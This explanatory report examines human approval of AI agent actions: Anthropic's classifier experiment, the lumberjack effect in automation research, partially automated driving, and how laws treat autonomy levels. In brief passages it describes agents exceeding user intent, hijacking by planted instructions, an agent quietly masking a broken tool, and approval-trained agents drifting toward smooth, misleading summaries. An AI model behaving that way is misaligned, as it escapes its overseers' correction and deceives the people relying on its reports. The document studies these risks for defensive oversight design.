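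For the August experiment, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research company to do coding work in an environment set up for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not that the study was about approvals. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed. The classifier then judged the same commands.

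Anthropic reports that the testers refused 143 commands and the classifier blocked 937. The classifier blocked 800 that a tester had approved, and testers refused only six that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow from these:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

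Together, the testers and the classifier would have caught 943 commands (89.6%), only about half a percentage point more than the classifier alone.

The person adds so little partly because the person and the classifier tend to miss the same commands. Testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it allowed. Some commands were probably harder for both to recognize as dangerous. Ghanem's warning that two models may share blind spots seems to apply also to a model and a person.

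Testers also did worse as sessions went on. They refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. This decline is consistent with approval fatigue, although testers who click quickly may also be more likely to reach a fiftieth prompt. Fatigue can't explain all the misses, because testers missed about 83% of the dangerous commands even early in a session.

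Having an employee check every refund already cost the shop slightly more than no checks ($347 a day against $320) when the employee caught three in four wrong refunds. At a catch rate of 13.6%, it would cost $543 a day, which would further weaken the case for it. An employee who spends two minutes on each order should do better than a tester who glances at a command, but we can't tell from the experiment how much better.

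### How much weight the experiment can bear

With 1,053 testers, chance would move the human rate by only about two percentage points either way. The setting is a bigger concern. Anthropic was testing its own product, and it benefits when people let Claude run for longer. The testers may have been careless because none of their own files were at stake, though knowing that someone was evaluating them should have made them more careful. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment can't show whether people improve after a scare. A programmer who has lost a day's work to a bad command, for example, may read prompts closely for months.

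The classifier may also do worse on less obvious dangers. It missed 17% of the 52 real cases in Anthropic's earlier test, in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out any harmful action that nobody noticed.

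Anthropic's evidence from real use agrees with the experiment but is weaker. Among sessions its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained severe harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. If people follow that advice, the riskiest work ends up in the manual group, which would then have a higher rate of harm even if manual review worked just as well.

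Outside organisations ran two further tests. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, attacked the classifier with synthetic cases, and the classifier's miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. Trajectory Labs tried to hijack agents with planted instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against Claude models in auto mode. The second result is weak evidence of the classifier's effectiveness, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Claude models even with the checks bypassed.

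The case for the classifier is still strong for people who click through prompts, because real users would have to catch more than six times as many dangerous commands as the testers did to match it. The experiment is much less informative about a careful reviewer who sees three prompts a day, and Anthropic doesn't claim that its classifier replaces that kind of reviewer.

### People push back on plans

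Claude Code's users seem to approve commands with little scrutiny, rejecting only 3% of single permission requests, but they reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. A plan is presented before the work starts, in ordinary language, and concerns something the user has an opinion on, whereas a command comes up in the middle of the work and may be hard to read.

This suggests moving human review from commands to plans, but many of the users in the 39% probably wanted a different design and hadn't spotted any danger. A good plan can also lead to a bad action. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a review of AI agents, points out that someone who approves a high-level plan can't catch an error in the details of a later step.

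The shop could divide the checking between an employee and software. Suppose the agent proposes to refund all 60 customers who bought a kettle from a bad batch. An employee is well placed to judge whether the shop should offer refunds or replacements, and whether customers who haven't complained should get anything. Software is better at checking that each payment goes to the right card and doesn't exceed the price paid.

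### The case for repairing approval

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell and colleagues blame poor oversight largely on design. Companies tell users to check an agent's work but give them almost no means of doing so. Users have to supervise the agent while doing their own work, and it produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. On this view, the 13.6% measures how people respond to a badly designed prompt. Passi and Singh (2026), in *The Oversight Fallacy*, a primer based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, also argue that agents need more than a human in the loop, because a small mistake can spread quickly through connected systems.

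Mitchell and colleagues also describe how careless approvals could make agents worse. Developers often train and evaluate agents on user approval. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour confident, easily skimmed summaries, which make the next user less likely to look closely. The paper presents this loop as a risk but doesn't measure it.

Its proposals fall into six groups:

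| Group | What it includes | In the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | Reviewers record their own view first, choose when to see the agent's advice, or answer a question such as what would change their mind | The employee decides what a claim deserves before the agent's proposal appears |
| Decision design | Fewer approvals, related actions in one batch, automated checks where no judgment is needed | Software checks amounts, and the employee reviews 20 kettle claims together |
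| Monitoring | Tracking review times and refusals, planting known errors | A manager slips a false claim into the queue |
| Training | Practice without AI, lessons in spotting errors and one's own fatigue | The employee settles ten claims a week alone |
| Workload | Breaks, rotation and shifts | Two employees swap between approvals and packing |
| Role design | Competent reviewers who gain nothing by approving | No bonus depends on how many refunds go out |

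Mitchell and colleagues build on earlier research about people and automation, but they don't test any of these measures on agents and call for others to do so. They also acknowledge that monitoring reviewers is a form of workplace surveillance, and that users may dislike designs that make them rely less on AI. The second problem could make these designs fail in a commercial product, because a user annoyed by the friction can switch to bypass mode.

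They consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine only returns results for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions. The distinction is fair, but their evidence that using AI erodes people's abilities is mixed. It includes self-reports and a brain-activity study of people writing essays, a task quite different from approving commands.

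The two sides are closer than they look, because "decision design" includes automated checks and limits within which the agent needs no approval, and auto mode provides both. Mitchell and colleagues add a plan for using the human attention that this frees. Beating the classifier would be very hard, but a redesigned prompt is worth using if it catches things that the classifier misses. If reviewers had refused half of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier allowed, instead of six, the combined catch rate would have risen to 94.5%.

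### When neither answer is wrong

People may also approve decisions they think they made themselves. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, the paper behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied 50 professional analysts who used Claude Code to evaluate an advisory programme for a fictional farming cooperative. The analysts had to make four analytical choices and then recommend whether to expand or end the programme. Each decision had two defensible options. One choice was whether to measure crop yield per hectare or per dollar spent (Turner, *AI advice and expert judgment*, 2026).

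For each choice, a secret coin flip determined which option the agent would favour, and the agent then made an honest case for it. If the agent had no influence, the analysts would have agreed with it about half the time, but on the four analytical choices they agreed 86% of the time. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

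The coin flip for the recommendation had no statistically significant effect. But the agent's leanings on the four earlier choices predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common one. A manager who reviewed only the final recommendation, however carefully, would have missed the earlier choices that predicted it.

The result also bears on Mitchell and colleagues' proposal that reviewers form a view first. *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (Cornelißen, 2026), a German account of the study, reports that when analysts had already taken a side and the agent disagreed, 60% of them switched. Committing first may help, since 60% is well below 86%, but it clearly isn't enough by itself. The comparison is rough because the analysts who took a side early may have been more confident to begin with.

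An analyst might sensibly accept an unnoticed nudge between two good options in return for far fewer errors. 凤凰网's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news article on the study, reports that 55% of analyses done without the agent had severe flaws, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it. The nudge becomes a problem when an organisation treats the analyst's signature as an independent check on the agent. It matters even more if thousands of analysts use the same model, because in a separate test without assigned leanings, the agent picked the same five options in 91% of runs.

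The experiment is limited because the researchers told the agent to take a side, the data were synthetic, and the analysts knew the methods but not the subject. Experience didn't reliably protect them, although 50 people are too few to rule out a moderate benefit. *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma et al., 2026) reports a more encouraging result from 20 professionals who took the same data-science test with the same agent. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions, and experts more often slowed down to examine the agent's work. The two findings are compatible because expertise helps people recognise an invalid solution but may not help much when both options are valid and the agent argues for only one.

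The remedies take little effort to try. Anthropic's researchers suggest that agents make the best case for each option, or ask for the user's view before giving their own. If the shop's agent always recommends a replacement over a refund, the employee could have it argue for the refund too.

### A trial of better prompts

Neither side has yet shown how effective well-designed approval can be. Anthropic compared its classifier with ordinary prompts, and Mitchell and colleagues proposed better prompts without testing them. An independent trial could randomly assign programmers, working on their own projects, to one of four arrangements: ordinary prompts, redesigned prompts, the classifier alone, or the classifier with redesigned human review of plans and high-stakes actions. The trial would plant commands that, as in Anthropic's experiment, would do nothing if someone approved them.

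The trial should run for months. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026), itself a three-month study, notes that most experiments on how people work with AI are short laboratory studies, which can't show whether reviewers stay alert once the novelty wears off. The trial should also count false alarms, time spent and how well people recover from mistakes, since a reviewer who refuses everything would have a perfect catch rate. It would need roughly 900 planted commands to include 100 that only a person could catch, because the classifier misses about one in nine.

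If reviewers with redesigned prompts still caught only about 5% of those 100, Anthropic would have little reason to keep asking people to approve individual commands. If they caught half, and still did in the third month, Anthropic would have removed a safeguard it could have fixed.

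## Whether partial autonomy is more dangerous than full autonomy or none

Under partial autonomy, a machine does most of the work, and a person has to notice when it goes wrong and take over. This is harder than answering a permission prompt, because nothing tells the person when to look. Partial autonomy could therefore be more dangerous than a person doing the whole job or a machine that needs no supervision. Most of the evidence comes from control rooms, cockpits and cars, where people have supervised machines for decades.

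### Why automation can make the remaining job harder

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) explains how automating an industrial plant can make its operator's job harder. Designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to the operator, who usually has to watch the machine and take over when it fails.

Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a process smoothly to a new setting with a few actions, but after a long time spent only watching, they may overshoot and have to correct, as a novice does. Operators usually take over after something has gone wrong, when the job needs more skill than normal. Bainbridge also worried that the first people to supervise automated plants relied on skills they had learned through years of manual work, and that later generations would never acquire those skills.

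To take over, the operator also needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Operators of manual plants would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for this, but someone who has to take over suddenly doesn't have that time.

Even highly motivated people can pay attention for only about half an hour to a display where almost nothing happens, so asking operators to watch more carefully isn't a realistic solution. An alarm can detect problems instead, but then somebody has to notice if the alarm breaks. Keeping a log doesn't ensure that operators pay attention, since people can write down numbers without taking them in. The machine may also compensate for a fault so that nobody notices it until the process can no longer be controlled, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

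Suppose the shop's agent settles 380 of the day's 400 claims and passes the 20 hardest to an employee. The employee used to learn the returns policy by handling easy claims, but now sees only the claims where knowing it well matters most. Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. The most reliable systems may therefore need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. That spending could reduce what the shop saves on staff by using an agent.

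### What 18 experiments found

Bainbridge's argument implies a trade-off that human factors researchers call the "lumberjack effect". A more automated system should help more when it works and cause more trouble when it fails, just as a taller tree falls harder. The main evidence that Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues cite in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect* is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments, which three of them wrote with another colleague. Each experiment compared designs with different degrees of automation, a measure that covers both which stages of a task are automated and how much each stage is automated.

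| Outcome | Experiments with data | Average correlation with degree of automation (Kendall's tau) |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | 0.509 |
| Performance after the automation broke down | 9 | −0.337 |
| Situation awareness (knowing what the system is doing and will do next) | 11 | −0.294 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.242 |

Kendall's tau measures how well two rankings agree. It is the number of pairs of designs that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If a shop tests three refund agents, and the more automated agent does better in two of the three pairs and worse in the other, tau is (2 − 1)/3, or 0.33. If there were no ties, a tau of 0.509 would mean that the more automated design had better routine performance in about 75% of pairs, and a tau of −0.337 would mean that it did worse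 after a breakdown in about 67%.

Tau measures how consistent a pattern is, not how large the effect. A breakdown that delays the work by a second and one that causes a crash could both produce a tau of −1. The shop therefore can't use these figures to judge whether better routine performance makes up for worse failures. The evidence is also mixed on situation awareness, which fell in five experiments, rose in two and showed no effect in four.

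The harm was most likely when automation went from analysing information to selecting actions. In the six experiments that crossed this boundary, more automation went with better routine performance (tau = 0.68) but worse performance after a breakdown (tau = −0.90). People may understand a situation better when they must choose what to do. This pattern came from a post hoc search of the data, so it needs a separate test. If it holds, an agent that gathers the evidence on a claim and leaves the decision to an employee would keep that employee better prepared than one that also proposes the refund.

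*What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment in which people steered a simulated robot arm by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. The automation worked perfectly through several hours of practice and six trials. On the seventh, wrong coordinates sent the line into a table. The autopilot gave the best routine performance but the worst results when the coordinates were wrong. The guidance line alone improved routine performance and did little harm when it failed.

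This evidence doesn't show that partial autonomy is the most dangerous level. Endsley and Kiris (1995) gave people different amounts of help from an expert system on a navigation task, and found that intermediate automation best preserved awareness and the ability to take over. They thought people lost awareness mainly because they had stopped processing information actively. The meta-analysis found no such ideal middle, because each increase in automation seemed to add some risk. But its results on automation failures come only from designs in which a person had to take over, so they can't show what happens when a system no longer needs that person.

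### The dispute over professional operators

All but four of the 18 experiments used students as participants. *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2019) tested the prediction on licensed crews in a full nuclear power plant simulator. Eight crews worked through procedures by hand and with three degrees of computer assistance, and had to deal with a valve that stuck open. Crews with more automation did not handle the valve significantly worse. Their situation awareness improved, which is the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts.

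Wickens and colleagues replied that this was not a proper test:

- The valve failed, but the software that was helping the crews kept working.
- The awareness measure asked operators which readings were important, not what the readings were.
- The study did not measure routine performance, so it could not show a trade-off.
- Eight crews may have been too few to reveal a difference.
- The operators' own ratings did suggest that more automation left them further out of the loop.

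In *The Harder They Fall* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their conclusion. They added data from two more test scenarios, greatly increasing the statistical power, and still found no significant effect on response time or task performance. This largely answers the complaint about sample size.

The complaint about the valve is harder to dismiss. If the bank's payment system fails while the shop's agent works normally, the agent can help an employee sort it out, and a more capable agent may help more. But if the agent has misread the returns policy, its help is the problem. The nuclear study is good evidence about the first kind of failure but offers little about the second.

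Other studies suggest that professionals are affected too. *Impact of Automation*, by Balfe and colleagues, confirmed some of the laboratory findings with expert participants in a complex simulation. Wickens also reports an experiment in which 48 people with air traffic control experience used software that recommended how to keep aircraft apart. After a run of good advice, the software recommended a manoeuvre that would bring one aircraft too close to another. Many participants failed to prevent the conflict, but those with an extra display of the aircraft's altitudes did much better, and the display didn't make routine work worse.

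A shop could copy this cheaply by showing the customer's photograph and the original order beside the agent's proposal. The lumberjack effect probably applies when the automation fails, but these studies don't establish how large it is in professional work. The air traffic result suggests better displays can reduce it.

### Drivers who only have to watch

Level 2 cars put ordinary drivers in the position of Bainbridge's operators, since the car steers and controls its speed but the driver must watch the road. Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 studies with 1,482 participants to compare partially automated driving with manual driving. They found no overall difference in mental workload, but drivers looked away from the road more with the automation on. The difference was about half a standard deviation,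 which researchers usually call a medium effect.

The evidence that drivers took up other tasks, such as texting, was weaker. The increase was large in three groups tested in simulators but not statistically significant on real roads. Two of the road studies found that people experienced with partial automation gave more attention to other tasks while using it. Short studies of new users may therefore underestimate the problem.

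How drivers use their spare attention seems to matter more than how much of it they have. *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving on workload* (De Winter, Happee and colleagues, 2014) reviewed earlier research, much of it on more advanced automation. Drivers whose cars handled both steering and speed completed 2.6 times as many tasks on a screen as manual drivers. They were more aware of their surroundings than manual drivers if they had a reason to look for hazards, and less aware if they were busy with something else.

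Looking away from the road while using partial automation can be fatal. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated two crashes from early 2024 that together killed three people. In both, according to its *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode*, a Ford using the company's BlueCruise system hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. The Truth About Cars' *NTSB Blames Ford BlueCruise In Fatal Crashes, Asks For Federal Oversight* quotes the finding that neither the driver nor the system braked or steered just before impact.

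The investigators blamed both crashes partly on drivers relying too much on the automation. In San Antonio, the navigation screen had probably distracted the driver. In Philadelphia, the driver was speeding, impaired by alcohol and probably using a phone. Collision Repair Mag reports criticism that Ford's driver monitoring "did not effectively mitigate visual distraction and driver disengagement". The Philadelphia driver might well have crashed a manual car too. Moments earlier, another driver had swerved around the same stopped vehicles, lost control and hit the roadside barriers. These investigations show how supervision can fail, but two crashes are too few to estimate how often it does.

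### Why Waymo skipped supervised driving

Google's self-driving car project, which later became Waymo, decided against selling a system that drivers would have to supervise. In 2013 it let employees try a motorway system, and cameras caught some of them napping, putting on make-up and using their phones. John Krafcik, then Waymo's chief executive, explained in 2017 that people found it hard to take over because they had lost track of what was happening around them. The company concentrated on cars that would never need a passenger to take over, though it still tested partial autonomy during development, with trained drivers supervising.

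Waymo's low crash rate shows that going straight to full autonomy can work, but not that a supervised product would have been worse, because Waymo never released one for comparison.

Level 3 is a compromise between the two approaches. The car monitors the road, which people do badly, but the driver may still have to take over after half an hour of reading email, with too little warning to understand the traffic.

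Level 3 hasn't become the normal next step after Level 2. Mercedes-Benz and BMW have sold cars with Level 3 features for limited motorway use, but many carmakers are now focusing on "Level 2+". Claims Journal's *NTSB Holding Hearing on Two Fatal Ford Hands-Free Crashes* (2026) notes that Ford plans its first "eyes-off" system for 2028. Vasta and Biondi found only one road study that compared Level 3 with manual driving, so it remains uncertain whether Level 3 is safer than Level 2.

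### Why crash rates do not settle the question

Comparing crashes per mile at each level can mislead because people use each level on different roads. Suppose manually driven cars crash once per million miles on motorways and four times per million in town, and drive half their miles on each. Their overall rate is 2.5 crashes per million miles. Suppose also that partial automation makes crashes 50% more likely on both kinds of road, but drivers use it on motorways for 90% of their miles. Its overall rate is 1.95, so it looks 22% safer even though it is more dangerous on both kinds of road.

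Weather, the age of the car and the kind of person who buys it can distort the comparison in the same way. Drivers may also switch the system off when the road gets difficult, which adds the hardest miles to the manual total. If a driver takes control one second before a crash, someone has to decide which level to count the crash under.

The records are also incomplete. After the BlueCruise investigations, the NTSB called for requirements to record crash data and send automatic crash notifications. Researchers would also need to know how many miles people drive with each system on, and on which roads. They could then compare similar cars on the same roads in the same conditions, which would be far more informative than national averages.

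### Agents can wait, but they can also work unseen

Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown after a failure when it is simple and cheap, and considered systems that can't stop, such as an aircraft in flight, the harder problem. A refund agent can usually wait for a person, so a sudden human takeover is less dangerous than in a car. The exception is when the agent has to stop partway through a job.

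When an agent pauses, the employee has time to think but doesn't yet know what the agent has been doing. Suppose it has spent five hours writing to customers about a bad batch of kettles, and stops when one of them claims that it promised both a refund and a replacement. The employee must first find out what the agent promised, whether it said the same to others, and why. If they read only the agent's summary, they may repeat its mistake. The shop should therefore allow time for reading the messages themselves, just as plant operators once arrived early for their shifts to get a feel for the plant.

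Agents' failures may also be harder to notice than those of industrial machines. If the refund tool stops working, a resourceful agent might offer store credit instead. Customers still get an answer and the queue keeps shrinking, so nobody learns that the tool is broken until people complain about the credit. A control system can hide a fault in the same way, by compensating for it until it is too late. The shop could require the agent to report every failed tool call, even when it finds another way to finish the job.

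Bainbridge's warning about artificial failures also applies to testing reviewers with planted errors. If a machine seems to fail more often than it does, operators stop trusting it and may do the work twice. The employee should therefore learn afterwards which false claims were tests, or they may underestimate the agent.

### When the middle is worst

A person who catches even a few of an agent's errors should make it safer than it would be alone, provided they cause no new ones and nothing else changes. Partial autonomy can therefore be worse than full autonomy only if the person does harm, or if the shop relies on them and omits other safeguards. The second seems more likely, and the numbers below illustrate it for 400 refunds a day. The agent gets 2% of refunds wrong, and an employee working alone gets 1% wrong. An employee who watches the agent catches 13.6% of its errors, the rate at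 which testers stopped dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment.

| Design | Wrong refunds that go out each day |
|---|---|
| An employee decides every claim | 4 |
| The agent pays and an employee watches | 6.9 |
| The agent pays alone, with no other change | 8 |
| The agent pays alone, and new payment rules block five of its eight errors | 3 |
| The agent has the same payment rules and an employee watches | 2.6 |

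Partial autonomy produces 6.9 wrong refunds if the shop treats the employee as its safeguard, more than either manual work or a fully autonomous agent with good payment rules. It produces the fewest if the shop keeps the employee and adds the same rules. Waymo's decision makes sense in these terms, because a company that can't blame an inattentive driver has to build a car that can handle its own failures.

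Partial autonomy is therefore most likely to be the most dangerous option when the owner relies on a person to catch rare, hard-to-see failures, and that person no longer does enough of the work to recognise them. The danger is greater if the harm happens before the person can understand the situation and act, as on a motorway or when an agent sends confidential data to a stranger. An owner can avoid most of these problems with refunds by holding each one until morning, then having it reviewed, with the customer's photograph beside it, by an employee who still settles some claims by hand.

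## Whether autonomy levels should carry legal force

When a refund agent pays a false claim that an employee failed to notice, the loss could fall on the employee, the shop or the company that sold the agent. Some lawmakers have used driving levels to settle this kind of question for cars. A level with legal force can determine who is liable, what a maker must test and what it may advertise. Most rules for AI agents don't give levels legal force.

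### Laws that use driving levels

SAE describes its levels as technical, but California gave them legal effect. The California Code of Regulations defines an autonomous vehicle as one that meets SAE's definition of Level 3, 4 or 5, and excludes driver assistance that needs a person's active control or monitoring. A company that tests a Level 3 car on public roads therefore needs a state permit, while the owner of a Level 2 car needs only a driving licence. The legislature also wrote the SAE standard into the statute in 2021, according to the California DMV's *Update Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2022).

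The regulation adopts the April 2021 edition of SAE's standard "as may be revised". SAE is working on a revision. If its committee moved the line between Levels 2 and 3, the change could affect who needs a permit without any legislator voting on it.

China also regulates by level. Its first mandatory standard for L3 and L4 automated driving systems takes effect on 1 July 2027 (SESEC, *China Issues First Mandatory Standard for L3/L4 Automated Driving System*). Carmakers will have to build end-to-end safety systems before they put such cars on the road (Cheng, 2026, *China unveils first mandatory safety rules for autonomous vehicles*). A separate mandatory standard for driver assistance takes effect six months earlier and includes requirements for data recording and user training (AutoTechInsight, *Mainland China issues mandatory standard for combined driver assistance systems*). A Chinese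 carmaker whose system is at a lower level therefore still faces mandatory rules, though different ones.

Levels also affect liability. UN Regulation 171 covers systems that help a driver steer and control speed, which the UN commission behind the vehicle rules treats as SAE Level 2 (UNECE, 2024). Under the regulation, a driver using these systems remains fully responsible for controlling the car (EUR-Lex).

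Once the person is no longer driving, however, the level doesn't determine who becomes responsible. The online glossary *Automated Driving Roles* shows that two states can hold different people responsible for the same violation by the same Level 4 car. Texas treats the driving system as the operator but generally sends the traffic ticket to the vehicle's owner or the company authorised to run it. In California, the operator is whoever sits in the driver's seat or, if the seat is empty, whoever caused the system to engage.

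### The UK's user-in-charge

The UK Parliament's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* defines self-driving without using SAE's numbered levels. A car passes the Act's "self-driving test" if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and the car can do so safely and legally. A car travels autonomously when equipment controls it and nobody is monitoring it in order to intervene immediately if needed. The government applies the test to particular places and circumstances, so a car might pass on motorways and fail in towns.

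The government then puts each self-driving feature into one of two categories. A "user-in-charge" feature needs a person who is in a position to take control but isn't driving. A "no-user-in-charge" feature needs no such person, but a licensed operator must oversee the journey and respond to problems. Every authorised car also has an "authorised self-driving entity", a company or person that must make sure the car keeps passing the test. The government may suspend or withdraw the authorisation if the car commits a single traffic infraction.

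The category determines who is legally responsible for bad driving. If a car speeds while its user-in-charge reads email, the user has not committed a speeding offence under the UK Parliament's Act, though they must still pay tolls and are responsible for where they leave the car parked. When the car signals them to take over, they keep this immunity until a transition period ends, and the car must drive safely and legally until then. The car must also deal safely with a user who never responds. If it doesn't, the user keeps the immunity.

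People lose this protection if they tamper with the car to make it drive itself outside its authorised conditions. It is a crime to use a car with nobody in a position to control it unless it has an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the car kills someone.

This is a better test than a maker's label, because the car must also be capable of what the maker intends. But the test still depends first on that intention, so a company that tells drivers to watch the road stays outside the scheme, however well its car drives. The Act makes this less advantageous by reserving certain marketing terms for authorised vehicles (Slaughter and May, *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*). As another remedy, the California DMV (2025) proposed also covering test cars designed with the goal of reaching Level 3 or above.

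The UK scheme has no track record yet because the government hasn't brought the full authorisation system into force. Maílis Carrilho of Net Zero Compare (2026) reports that the government is aiming for 2027.

### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the UN's vehicle forum adopted two closely matched sets of rules for cars that drive themselves. Carmakers must show that a car drives at least as well as a competent human, run an audited safety management system and keep monitoring the car's performance after sale (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The rules do not cover assisted driving (CTV News, *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*).

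Like the UK Act, the UN rules use two categories instead of SAE's numbers. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle security company Autocrypt, explains that the categories depend on whether a feature needs a fallback user who takes control when asked. The car must check that this user is ready before it hands over control.

A car's category doesn't show that it is safe, so the maker has to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the remaining risk is not unreasonable. The rules rely on safety cases and monitoring more than on tests with fixed pass marks, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). Consumer Reports (2026) told the US road safety regulator that without independent review, a safety case could become a formality, with the maker alone deciding whether its car is safe enough.

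Neither set is binding yet. Under a notice dated 30 July (United Nations, 2026), countries have six months to object to the set that governs vehicle approvals. It will enter into force unless more than a fifth of them object, so the likely date is late January 2027. UN News had expected the rules to take effect sooner, in about a month. The other set has no effect until a country writes it into its own law. The law firm Sidley Austin, in *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), thinks the United States almost certainly won't do this but expects the rules to influence American regulators anyway.

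### Rules for AI in general

The EU's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", but the Act contains no scale for measuring them. The phrase is one of the criteria for whether software counts as AI, and a system needs only some independence from human involvement to meet that criterion.

Under the EU AI Act, the legal duties attached to an AI system depend mostly on its purpose. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override its output and stop it. Autonomy affects how much oversight is required, because oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

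The shop's agent probably isn't high-risk under the Act even if it pays every refund unsupervised, while software that ranks job applicants generally is, even if a recruiter makes each decision. Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery.

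An older EU law, the General Data Protection Regulation, does have an autonomy threshold. Article 22 restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company might try to avoid the restriction by having an employee sign whatever the computer proposes. In 2023, the EU's top court made this harder when it ruled that a credit score can count as an automated decision if the lender relies on it heavily. Courts can therefore apply Article 22 even when a human nominally makes the decision, but the ruling came more than five years after the law took effect.

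ISO/IEC 22989, an international standard for AI terms, has numbered levels from 0 (no automation) to 6 (autonomy). A Level 5 system performs its whole mission without outside intervention. A Level 6 system can also change its goals or intended domain without oversight. An unattended refund agent would be at Level 5, so a contract that used the standard's definition and restricted only "autonomous" (Level 6) systems wouldn't cover it. The standard is voluntary, and its levels don't impose any duties.

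Singapore's 2026 framework for agentic AI, from IMDA, is voluntary too. It recommends controls based on overall risk, and an agent's autonomy is only one factor in that risk. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began an AI Agent Standards Initiative to support voluntary standards for secure agents that can identify themselves and work together. The initiative doesn't attach duties to autonomy levels.

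### Weapons

US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, last rewritten in 2023, requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and the situation rather than on a fixed scale, which gives the department a lot of discretion.

The directive's definitions have more practical effect. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets that an operator has selected, while an autonomous one can select and engage targets once someone activates it. Most autonomous weapons need approval from senior officials before development and again before use. Some supervised systems that defend bases and ships from attack are exempt, presumably because a missile may arrive before anyone could approve a response. Whether a weapon needs approval therefore depends on both its autonomy and its purpose.

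International rules are further off. Governments have discussed autonomous weapons in Geneva since 2014, under a UN convention on conventional weapons. An expert group had been working on elements of a possible agreement before governments decided in November 2026 to begin drafting rules. The United States and Russia have resisted a binding treaty.

| Rule | How it describes autonomy | Does that trigger a duty? |
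|---|---|---|
| California vehicle rules | SAE Levels 3–5 | Yes, permits |
| China's vehicle standards | Levels 3 and 4, with separate rules for driver assistance | Yes, from 2027 |
| UN Regulation 171 | Assistance treated as SAE Level 2 | Yes, and the driver stays responsible |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | With or without a user-in-charge | Yes, once in force |
| UN rules of June 2026 | With or without a fallback user | Yes, once in force |
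| EU AI Act | "Varying levels of autonomy" | Not by itself, but it affects how much oversight a high-risk system needs |
| ISO/IEC 22989 | Levels 0–6 | No |
| Singapore's framework | One risk factor among several | No |
| US standards work on agents | No legal levels | No |
| US weapons directive | Semi-autonomous or autonomous | Yes, senior review for most autonomous weapons |

When autonomy does trigger a legal duty, the rule usually depends on one or two questions about a person's role, such as whether someone has to watch the road, rather than on an overall score.

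### Autonomy certificates

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate that would set the highest level at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. An outside body would issue it, perhaps a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a nonprofit such as METR, or a company. It would work like this:

1. The developer gives the body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher.
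2. The body runs its own private tests.
3. If the agent passes, the developer receives a certificate for that level. If not, the developer revises the agent or the case and tries again.
4. The certificate stays with the agent's data, where other developers and agents can read it.

A change to the agent's tools or environment can invalidate the certificate, and the developer must then renew it, though minor changes could be reviewed faster. This is sensible but could be slow. Suppose the refund agent gets six new models and 12 new or altered tools a year, each at a different time, and each review takes three weeks. The 18 reviews would take 54 weeks, so the agent would almost never have a valid certificate. The faster review would have to cover most changes.

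Feng and colleagues also concede that two levels can be about equally risky. If a Level 4 agent can do something dangerous after one easy approval, it may be about as dangerous as a Level 5 agent that needs no approval. The certificate would be more informative if it also recorded how reliably the approver refuses bad requests.

### A liability scheme modelled on the UK Act

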